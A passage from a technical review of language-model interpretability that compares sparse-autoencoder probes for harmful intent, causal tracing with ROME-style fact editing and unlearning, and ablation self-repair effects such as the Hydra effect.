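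A low score from the original probe doesn't prove that the information has gone, since the reconstruction may hold it along a different direction. A new probe trained on the reconstruction would reveal this. (Training a new probe on the error is less informative. If the dictionary rebuilds 90% of a direction and leaves 10% in the error, a new probe can compensate with weights ten times as large and may do just as well, although hardly anything is missing.)

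| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The original probe and a new probe both do badly on the reconstruction | The dictionary discarded the information |
| The original probe does badly on the reconstruction, but a new one does well | The information survives along other directions |
| A new probe does well on the reconstruction, but probes on a few latents do badly | The dictionary spread the information over many latents |

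Smith and colleagues trained new probes on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activation. On familiar prompts, their AUROC was only 0.0018 lower than that of probes on the raw activation. On unfamiliar prompts, it was 0.048 lower with the original dictionary and 0.039 lower with one further trained on chat data. On these unfamiliar prompts, the new probes wrongly ranked about 4% to 5% of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for the probe on the raw activation. The reconstruction kept enough information to recognise harmful requests like those in the training data, but lost some that would have helped with new jailbreaks.

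Chat training reduced this loss by less than a fifth, but it considerably improved the best single latent. Most of its benefit probably came from latents that matched the concept better, rather than from recovering lost information. The problems in the table's first and last rows therefore both seem to be present.

### What the reconstruction error contains

If the error were random noise, losing it would hardly matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether it was random by fitting a matrix $B$ so that $Bh$ predicted the error as well as possible. They used dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and checked the predictions on activations not used for fitting.

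A linear prediction is informative because some faults leave errors that are easier to predict linearly than others. If the model has a feature along the unit direction $v$ that the dictionary lacks, the error contains $(v^\top h)\,v$, which is linear in $h$, so the matrix can predict it exactly. A latent that switches off whenever its feature is weak leaves an error that is harder to predict, because it grows with the feature and then suddenly disappears once the latent switches on.

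About half of the variance in the error was linearly predictable, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The size of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. This suggests the dictionaries had left out many linear features. Engels, Smith and Tegmark ruled out another explanation, that the dictionaries had just made every latent a little too weak.

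Larger dictionaries had smaller errors, but in the middle layers nearly all the improvement was in the linearly predictable part of the error. The unpredictable part stayed about the same size for a given number of active latents. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark trained new dictionaries on the two parts separately, the dictionary for the unpredictable part reconstructed its input less accurately, and its latents were harder to interpret. Still, leaving out either part worsened the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to that part's size.

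A dictionary's training data also affect what it leaves out. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained dictionaries on 195,000 medical questions and answers and compared them with Gemma Scope dictionaries, which were trained on text covering many subjects. The medical dictionaries explained 15–20% more of the variance, and their remaining error was less linearly predictable. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a general dictionary spends its latents on common patterns and leaves out specialised features that a narrower dictionary would include.

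They also describe the nonlinear remainder as smaller, which seems inconsistent with their own measurements. As a share of the activation's total variance, the measure they used, the remainder was larger for the medical dictionaries. The safer conclusion is that specialised training recovers missing linear features. Smith and colleagues' chat training fits this conclusion. So does a result from Connor Kissane and colleagues, cited by O'Neill and colleagues, that dictionaries trained on chat data had features for refusing requests that dictionaries trained on general text lacked.

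None of this shows that harmful intent was among the missing features. Smith and colleagues report no probe on the error itself, and even a successful probe would not show whether the model uses the information the probe detected.

### Three explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is that Gemma has a concept of harmful intent, and the dictionary either missed it or split it into pieces. Smith and colleagues list both possibilities. A commenter on their post suggested how the splitting might happen. Some concepts, such as the choice of a rhyming word, are discrete and suit a latent that is either on or off. Harmful intent may be closer to a running summary of the whole prompt. A sparse dictionary would divide that summary into many small groups of similar texts, and a probe could combine the groups that cover its training data and still miss a new jailbreak.

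Or the dictionary may be fine, and the probe may have found a category that people use but the model doesn't compute with. Another commenter used this idea to reconcile DeepMind's result with work Anthropic published at about the same time, in which features similar to a dictionary's gave useful accounts of a model's internal steps. On this view, a dictionary can find the units the model computes with, even though those units don't match human categories. The probe succeeds because the activation contains enough other information to work out the category. The lower AUROC on the reconstruction also fits this explanation, because the dictionary may have discarded some of that other information rather than a concept of harm.

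Smith and colleagues object that it would be surprising for a linear probe to generalise so well to other datasets and new jailbreaks if harmful intent were only a loose category that depended on who labelled the data. Gemma's developers also trained it to refuse harmful requests, and some concept of harmful intent would help it do that, though the boundaries of that concept might differ from the labellers'.

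The interpretability researcher Sam Marks doubts that the experiment tests dictionaries, because even a perfect dictionary might not produce sparse probes that generalise better than ordinary ones. The failure would then count against the idea that relying on a few sensible concepts makes a classifier robust. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap meant the dictionary had not found the right concepts, "whether because harmful intent isn't a true concept, or because our SAEs suck". Marks is right that the sparse probes alone can't settle the matter. The drop in performance for probes on the dictionary's reconstruction is stronger evidence against the dictionary, because those probes could use everything it had rebuilt.

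In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata questioned the reason for using dictionaries. Some neurons (single units inside an MLP) seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving unrelated features overlapping directions. Dictionary learning is meant to separate these features. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition and should study neurons directly. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, which treated a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90% of cases had one main function.

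There is some evidence for it. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer.

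But a small share of a large model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons per token each of 23 models needed to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

An argument about neurons may also not apply to DeepMind's result. Smith and colleagues used their probes and dictionaries on the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects features to share space in the residual stream but not in the neurons. If so, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and a dictionary could still be a sensible tool for the residual stream.

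### Experiments that could separate them

A good place to start is the part of the probe's signal that the dictionary misses. Subtracting

$$\frac{w^\top e}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\,w$$

from the activation removes exactly that part and leaves the probe with the same score as on the reconstruction. If the model then refuses fewer plainly harmful requests, and changes of the same size in random directions have no such effect, the dictionary has missed something that the model uses. If refusals stay the same, the probe may have found a category that the model doesn't use. That conclusion would need the usual checks for other copies of the information and for an ablation that comes too late. The probe should also have a penalty on its weights, since an unpenalised one may point along directions that the model ignores.

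Smith and colleagues used human judgements as labels, so a jailbroken request counted as harmful even if the model answered it. A commenter suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse. If a few latents predicted refusals under new jailbreaks as well as an ordinary probe did, but still did worse on the human labels, the dictionary would probably be capturing the model's own categories. If the latents failed on both labels, the result would be less clear, because a jailbreak may suppress the refusal while the model still recognises the harm. Predicting refusals would then require more than a concept of harmful intent.

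Cammarata's view suggests comparing neurons with latents directly. One could train sparse probes on the MLP neurons in every layer up to layer 20, with the same number of inputs as the dictionary probes, and test them on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. If a few neurons performed nearly as well as the ordinary probe and the same number of latents did not, the dictionary would be a worse set of units than the model's own neurons. If the neurons also failed, harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few units of either kind.

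Testing Marks's objection requires a network whose true variables are known. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest models trained on board games, such as Othello-GPT. One could give a sparse probe the correct state of every square as input, without using a dictionary, and see whether it generalised better than an ordinary probe on the activations. If it didn't, even a perfect dictionary would have had little chance of passing DeepMind's test.

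## Editing facts in layers that tracing did not point to

Most of the conflicts so far involve a probe or a dictionary, but two kinds of intervention can also disagree. *Causal tracing* is a form of activation patching that looks for layers where restoring an activation recovers a fact the model has lost. The *locality assumption* is that if those layers store the fact, changing their weights should be the best way to change it. This assumption failed when researchers compared tracing and editing results for individual facts, although it had looked sound when they averaged over many facts.

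### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing. The method runs a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose correct continuation is "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the researcher saves every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary token vectors, so the model loses track of the subject and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
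3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts back one saved activation, at one token and one layer, and lets the model finish.

Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where the fact returns. Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI, could complete correctly. The average probability of the right answer was 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted one. Restoring activations helped most at the end of the prompt in the late layers, where the model is about to answer anyway, and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. At the subject's last token, the MLPs mattered much more than attention. Restoring a single MLP's output did almost nothing, so Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. The best group, centred on layer 17, raised the probability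 to 15.0%, recovering about a third of what the noise had removed.

They concluded that the middle MLPs look up facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of its name. To test this, they designed an editing method called ROME, which treats an MLP's output matrix $W$ as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the activity inside the MLP at the subject's last token. The value $v_*$ is an output vector that makes the model give a new answer, such as "Paris" for the Space Needle, and gradient descent finds it. ROME then changes the matrix to

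$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying by $k_*$ shows that $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$, so the edited MLP gives the new value for this subject. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and its inverse keeps changes to other stored memories small.

After these edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for nearly every test fact, and for 96.4% of rephrased prompts. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers and tokens, the edits carried over best to new wordings when made at the subject's last token around layer 18, close to the peak of the trace.

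### Tracing and editing, one fact at a time

This agreement is between two averages. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked the stricter question of whether a layer where a particular fact has a strong trace is a good layer in which to edit that fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers, and edited each fact at nine different layers. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which spreads an edit over several layers, usually edit layers 4 to 9 of this model. Many facts had their strongest traces elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

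For each fact and layer, Hase and colleagues computed two fractions,

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}, \qquad \text{rewrite score} = \frac{q_{\text{after}} - q_{\text{before}}}{1 - q_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the true answer and $q$ is the probability of the false answer that the edit is meant to insert. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between them was −0.13. At most other layers it was near zero. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%.

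ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the difference between the last layer and the others. But tracing did little better on measures with more room to vary. The choice of layer explained only 28% of the variance in how well ROME's edits carried over to paraphrases, and tracing added 2.4 percentage points.

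Hase and colleagues then tried to recover the link by making the editing task more like tracing. They edited with ROME, MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows the largest improvement from adding the tracing effect to a regression that already included the layer.

| Task | Aim of the edit | Extra variance explained, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a chosen false answer likely | 0.2 points |
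| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave under noise | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make the true answer unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make the true answer more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make the true answer likely despite noise on the subject | 3.2 points |

Tracing was almost useless for choosing which layer to edit when erasing a fact, even though one might expect a fact's location to matter most for that task. It helped most with fact forcing, which uses the same noisy input as the trace and has little practical use.

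### Facts in many layers, or edits that override them

A fact may be spread over so many layers that an edit almost anywhere reaches part of it, but this can't be the whole reason that edits succeed in layers that tracing did not point to. If it were, tracing should predict edit success better for facts that seem to occupy only a few layers. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on 74 facts with concentrated traces, and tracing still added only 0.2 points for ROME.

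They suggest instead that an edit can override a fact without touching the place that holds it, or in their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The residual stream makes this plausible. Suppose layers 16 to 20 together push the logit of "Seattle" up by 5 relative to "Paris". An edit in layer 6 that eventually pushes "Paris" up by 12 will win, even if the later layers go on adding "Seattle" as before. ROME doesn't have to find the old fact, because it adjusts $v_*$ until the model's final answer changes. (Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.)

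Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same freedom in where to edit when the task was making the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful. Following earlier work, they used probes to pick 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and steered those heads along the difference between their average outputs on true and false answers. This worked much better than steering random heads, but that is weaker evidence that the chosen heads are special than it seems. When Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as fine-tuning all the heads. Of 24 heads they sampled at random, 5 worked as well on their own, and none of those 5 had high probe accuracy.

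The probe-selected heads had apparently looked special because the original edits were weak. A successful edit is therefore little evidence of where a model stores something, unless the same effort fails at other locations. The probe-selected heads still had a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, so they may have some connection to truthfulness.

### What the noise does to a trace

The trace may also be wrong, because adding noise to the subject's tokens produces inputs that the model never saw in training, and later activations may be off-distribution as a result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared noise with *symmetric token replacement*, which swaps the subject for a similar one, such as replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". The corrupted prompt is still an ordinary sentence, but it has a different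 answer.

The experiment used 145 pairs of facts in GPT-2 XL and restored five MLP layers at a time. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16, but with replacement that peak hardly stood out. Across layer groups of different sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement.

Part of the reason may be that the two corruptions remove different information. Swapping one landmark for another preserves the information that the subject is a landmark, while heavy noise can destroy that as well. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise also disrupts the model's normal processing, and they looked for signs of this in GPT-2 small. Given "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", some of its attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. On normal prompts of this kind, these heads' attention to the correct name averaged 0.58. With noise on the second "John", their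 attention was split between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21.

That division might only mean that the heads no longer had the information about which name to copy. A restoration test gives stronger evidence. Zhang and Nanda restored the values of the earlier heads that signal to the copying heads which name to avoid. Under replacement, this recovered the whole logit difference (1.04, where 1 is full recovery). Under noise, it recovered only 0.49, so the noise must have damaged something else too.

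They do not conclude that traces made with noise are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak. More recently, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) checked the effect of noise and reports that it made the model produce garbled text in 6 of 10 test cases, which can inflate the measured recovery. The paper's main findings held when neutral words replaced the noise.

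When several layers are restored together, a sharp peak may also come partly from interactions between them. In GPT-2 XL, the peak from joint restoration was 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The result also depends on the prompt's wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three prompts and found the fact at layers 12, 16 and 20. Tracing seems better at finding a region of layers than at finding a single layer.

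None of this is enough to explain Hase and colleagues' result. They also located facts without noise, by setting MLP outputs to zero, and this did not predict edit success either. Zeroing is not a perfect control, because it can also push a network off-distribution. More importantly, ROME's edits succeeded in almost every layer, so there were no large differences among those layers for even a perfect map of where GPT-J stores its facts to predict.

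### Whether location predicts anything now

On average, tracing does sometimes indicate where edits work well. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to the early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and edits worked best in roughly the same region. Because the match was not exact, Park and Jo chose the layers for each model by trying the edits. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits also worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, because tracing can suggest a good region on average without showing which layer suits a particular fact.

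Unlearning, which trains a model to lose some knowledge and keep the rest, allows a cleaner test because researchers can decide in advance where the knowledge goes. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, taught two language models facts about fictitious authors while updating only a random 10% of the vectors that MLP neurons write. They then tried to remove the facts by updating either those vectors or a different random 10%. With four unlearning methods, the balance between forgetting the facts and keeping other knowledge was about the same either way, and no difference came close to statistical significance. Faulty tracing cannot explain this result, because the researchers chose the location themselves. But training that freezes most of a model is artificial, and ordinary training might store facts differently.

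The evidence on unlearning is mixed. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that many papers find large benefits from locating knowledge before unlearning it, and argues that this works for facts because further training does not easily move them out of the MLPs. Lee and colleagues' result is hard to reconcile with that explanation, because the facts they studied were also in MLPs.

Location may matter more for whether knowledge stays removed. In *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues stored invented people's personal details in known weights of two models, then tested three existing unlearning methods. They used AUROC to score how well the size and direction of each method's weight changes identified the storing weights. The best score, from SimNPO, was 0.515, barely above chance. An "oracle" method, for which they specified the weights to change, scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed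 email addresses almost as well as the oracle did.

The two differed more when Boglioni and colleagues tried to recover the addresses. They fine-tuned each model briefly on other people's details and then questioned it up to 200 times about each forgotten person. The oracle leaked the fewest addresses. For numerical details, the oracle and SimNPO did equally well. The oracle used a different training objective from SimNPO, so its advantage may not be entirely due to location.

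How much a model's facts overlap could also matter. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) held the data and the unlearning algorithms fixed and varied only the model. Models in which the unwanted knowledge was more separate from the rest lost less of what they were supposed to keep. Knowing exactly where a fact is stored is less useful if the same weights also support something worth keeping.

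### One failed assumption or two questions?

Hase and colleagues think that tracing and editing answer different questions, and the results support this view. Restoring layers 16 to 20 can bring the fact back in the same network where editing layer 6 changes the answer, so the two measurements are compatible by the test for a real conflict. A contradiction arises only when someone adds the locality assumption and infers from the trace which weights to edit.

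That assumption is wrong for changing a model's answers, or at least too weak to guide the choice of layer. The best evidence is Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which knowing the true location didn't help. The assumption may still be partly right for erasing knowledge so that it cannot easily return. A proper test would apply the same unlearning method to the true weights in one copy of the model and to an equal number of random weights in another, then try to recover the knowledge from both.

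## Components that matter less when removed than their direct effect predicts

Two measures of a component's importance can disagree about the same prediction. One is how much the component's output directly raises the logit of the predicted token, and the other is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the component. In language models, the fall is often much smaller than the direct effect. It should be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also remove information that later components use. This disagreement is more surprising than the one between tracing and editing, which are different interventions, so perhaps we shouldn't expect them to favour the same layers.

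### Direct effect and total effect

A transformer turns its final activation into logits by rescaling it and multiplying it by the *unembedding matrix*, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary. The final activation is the sum of everything the components wrote, so each logit is a sum too. If $c_i$ is the output of component $i$, $u$ is the predicted token's column and $S$ is the number that the rescaling divides by, the component's *direct effect* is

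$$\mathrm{DE}_i = \frac{c_i^\top u}{S}.$$

The *total effect* of ablating the component is the resulting change in the logit, including any change that comes through later layers. If the ablation removed the component's direct effect entirely and nothing else changed, the total effect would be $-\mathrm{DE}_i$.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct effects of components with the effects of ablating them, using a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They measured the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP on the model's top token for 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". Then they ablated each component by replacing its output with its outputs from other prompts, using 15 substitutes per prompt. The two measures were only weakly correlated except in the late layers, and the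 direct effect was larger on most prompts.

To find out why removing a layer mattered less than its direct effect predicted, McGrath and colleagues recalculated the later layers' direct effects after each ablation. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 raise the top token's logit more. They named this the Hydra effect. Several late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, also lowered it less after the ablation. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 23 of 32, its original direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' combined response. For ablations in the middle layers, the response restored about 70% of the lost logit.

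DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the explanation here, though earlier researchers had suspected it. Dropout randomly disables parts of a network during training, which encourages redundancy.

McGrath and colleagues use a toy network to show that a small total effect is ambiguous. An early component outputs $x$, which equals the input $u$ on a normal run, and a later component adds $f$, so the output is $x + f$. If $f = -x$, the later component always cancels the early one. If $f$ is instead 0 on a normal run and $u$ when $x$ is missing, the later component takes over from the early one. Setting $x$ to zero leaves the output unchanged in both cases, even though $x$ normally supplies the whole output in the second.

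### Partial and noisy repair

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on one narrow kind of prompt. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for the open model Pythia-1B. They define *self-repair* as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

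Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but on average it only partly made up for the removed attention head, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head.

Part of the effect comes from the final rescaling. Let $\ell$ be the correct token's original logit and $S'$ the divisor after the ablation. If no later component changes its output, then

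$$\Delta\ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit $\ell$ is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and removing it shrinks the activation so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The rescaling adds 0.30 to the logit and the lost contribution subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. More than half the loss seems to have been repaired, although no later component has compensated for the removal.

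Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as a rough guide because they had to cap some extreme fractions. Among the tokens where one head's direct effect was largest, they found that the divisor shrank on 91% under random-input ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

Another part of the self-repair comes from neurons that normally offset some of the head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. A few such neurons often did much of the repair, but they differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

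### Every ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the later units that seem to compensate for an ablated component were already responding to it in the intact model, and that ablation merely changes what they respond to. An ordinary ablation study can't test this because it compares the intact network with only one ablated version. Two points are consistent with both a unit that suddenly switches on and one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the earlier component's signal in steps.

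They asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they identified a *core* of one or two neurons that carried 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the correct answer. If a core neuron's activation is $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, fixing it at a value $v$ gives a *dose* of

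$$\lambda = \frac{2v - a - a'}{a - a'}.$$

The dose is +1 at the natural value $a$ and −1 at the partner's value, where the signal is inverted. The dose is 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes the two statements.

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later unit contributed to the correct answer. They replaced the unit's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where they had given the core the same dose, and recorded how much of the preference for the correct answer disappeared. The result was roughly a straight line,

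$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \mathrm{gain} \times \lambda.$$

The *own* term is what the unit contributes from information that reaches it by other routes. The *gain* is its response to the core. A unit with a negative gain is a *counterweight*, and one with a positive gain is a *relay*.

Take a unit with an own term of 1 and a gain of −2.

| Core's signal | Dose | Unit's contribution |
|---|---|---|
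| Intact | +1 | −1 |
| Half strength | +½ | 0 |
| Removed | 0 | +1 |
| Half inverted | −½ | +2 |
| Inverted | −1 | +3 |

The unit always adds 1 from elsewhere and subtracts twice the dose. It opposes the correct answer before the ablation and supports it afterwards because the ablation sets the dose to 0, which leaves nothing to subtract. Someone who saw only the intact and removed rows would wrongly think that the unit had switched on to compensate.

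Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units, chosen from the weights alone because their outputs promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. The gain was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. They fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance at the new doses, depending on the model. One neuron in layer 38 of Gemma contributed −2.1 with the signal intact and +1.1 with it inverted, summed over true and false statements.

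The weights also partly predicted the size of a gain. Gains tended to be larger when the direction the core writes to was more similar to the directions the unit reads from, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This suggests that the connection exists before ablation, although the same similarity predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in the three units that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because deletion tends to shrink the final activation, while replacing a neuron's activation with another natural value doesn't necessarily do so.

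### The name-copying heads in GPT-2 Small

The second test again used the prompts about John and Mary, on which some of GPT-2 Small's heads copy the right name to the output. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose in two of these heads and measured ten later heads from a circuit that other researchers had published. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The largest gain by far, −0.89, belonged to a head known for suppressing whatever token the model is about to predict. Two of the other three heads barely responded. The third head's response was curved, apparently because it receives the core's signal through the suppressing head. The response became almost straight when Ahmad and colleagues controlled the suppressing head as well.

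The law has limited scope. The four larger models did only one type of task, with the answer read at a single token, and both tasks have exactly two opposing answers. The response flattens when the dose leaves its natural range of −1 to +1. Within that range, the test doses lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might fit as well as a line. The ratio of counterweights to relays may also reflect how Ahmad and colleagues chose the units.

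Independent evidence suggests that layers oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer just wrote, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. When they scaled up a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly, almost linearly. When they removed the output, many of the next layers instead wrote in the direction of the removed output. A negative gain with a positive own term would produce this pattern, but Patrawala and colleagues measured the directions of the layers' outputs, not their contributions to an answer. They also warn that complete removal is unnatural and may trigger a separate mechanism.

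In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation for the name-copying circuit, which is that removing its main heads activates dormant backup heads. When they removed the three main copying heads, the model's preference for the correct name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also kept the rescaling fixed, about 80% of the growth in the backups' effect remained, measured by how much ablating them changes the output. Holding the backups at their usual outputs lowered the preference by a further 0.57, which shows that the backups were supporting the answer.

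These numbers fit either explanation. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact model, so they were not completely dormant, and a contribution released from a counterweight would support the answer just as one from a newly activated backup would. But the dose law may not account for all the growth. In Ahmad and colleagues' test, the gains of the seven backup heads add up to only about −0.32, whereas Gong and colleagues measured an increase of 1.11. The comparison is loose because the two teams removed different heads and measured contributions differently. Ahmad and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled out units that are unaffected by the core in the intact model and respond only after an ablation. Such units would be pathways the model does not normally use.

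Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, point out that the effect of patching a component also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Let $Y(i, j)$ be the output when the network runs on input $i$ and the component has its value from input $j$, where 1 is the clean input and 0 the corrupted one. Corrupting the component in a clean run has the effect $Y(1,1) - Y(1,0)$, while restoring it in a corrupted run has the effect $Y(0,1) - Y(0,0)$. The difference between them is the *interaction*,

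$$Y(1,1) - Y(1,0) - Y(0,1) + Y(0,0).$$

Suppose the output is 1 if either a main head or a backup head carries the right name, and 0 otherwise. Corrupting the backup in a clean run does nothing, because the main head still carries the name. Restoring the backup in a corrupted run raises the output from 0 to 1. The interaction between the two heads is −1, so anyone who only corrupts individual components will miss the backup.

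The interaction is zero if everything after the component responds linearly, and usually small when the two prompts are similar. For sentences that differed only in whether a word was singular or plural, the two methods ranked attention heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996, but the correlation was only 0.15 on one version of the name task in GPT-2 Medium.

### Why different kinds of ablation disagree

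If a later unit's contribution depends on the dose, the choice of replacement value affects the result. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, and its mean over all statements is 4. The table shows how the later unit with an own term of 1 and a gain of −2 responds on the true statement.

| Core's replacement | Value | Dose | Later unit's contribution |
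|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Mean | 4 | 0 | +1 |
| Value from another true statement | 6 | +1 | −1 |
| Value from a false statement | 2 | −1 | +3 |
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +5 |

Only mean ablation removes the neuron's signal. Substituting the activation from a random input either leaves the signal unchanged or inverts it, depending on which kind of statement that input is. On the true statement, zero ablation goes past inversion, and the real contribution would probably be below +5 because responses flatten out at such doses. On the false statement, zero ablation gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal it was meant to remove.

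Mean ablation works this well only when the mean lies near the midpoint between the pair's two activations. The formula for the dose divides by the difference between those activations, so when the difference is small, a slight mismatch produces a large dose. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, mean ablation reached doses of up to 5.1 in magnitude. In GPT-2 Small, it went outside the natural range on 40% of prompt pairs for one of the two copying heads and 8% for the other.

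The choice of ablation method also affects how researchers judge whole circuits. A common test ablates everything outside a proposed circuit to see whether the circuit alone can produce the behaviour. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the published name-copying circuit scored lower with random-input ablation than with mean ablation.

### Optimal ablation

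Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose choosing the replacement value by its consequences. They replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least damage on the task,

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x;\,a),\, f(x)\big)\Big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $f(x; a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart they are. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent.

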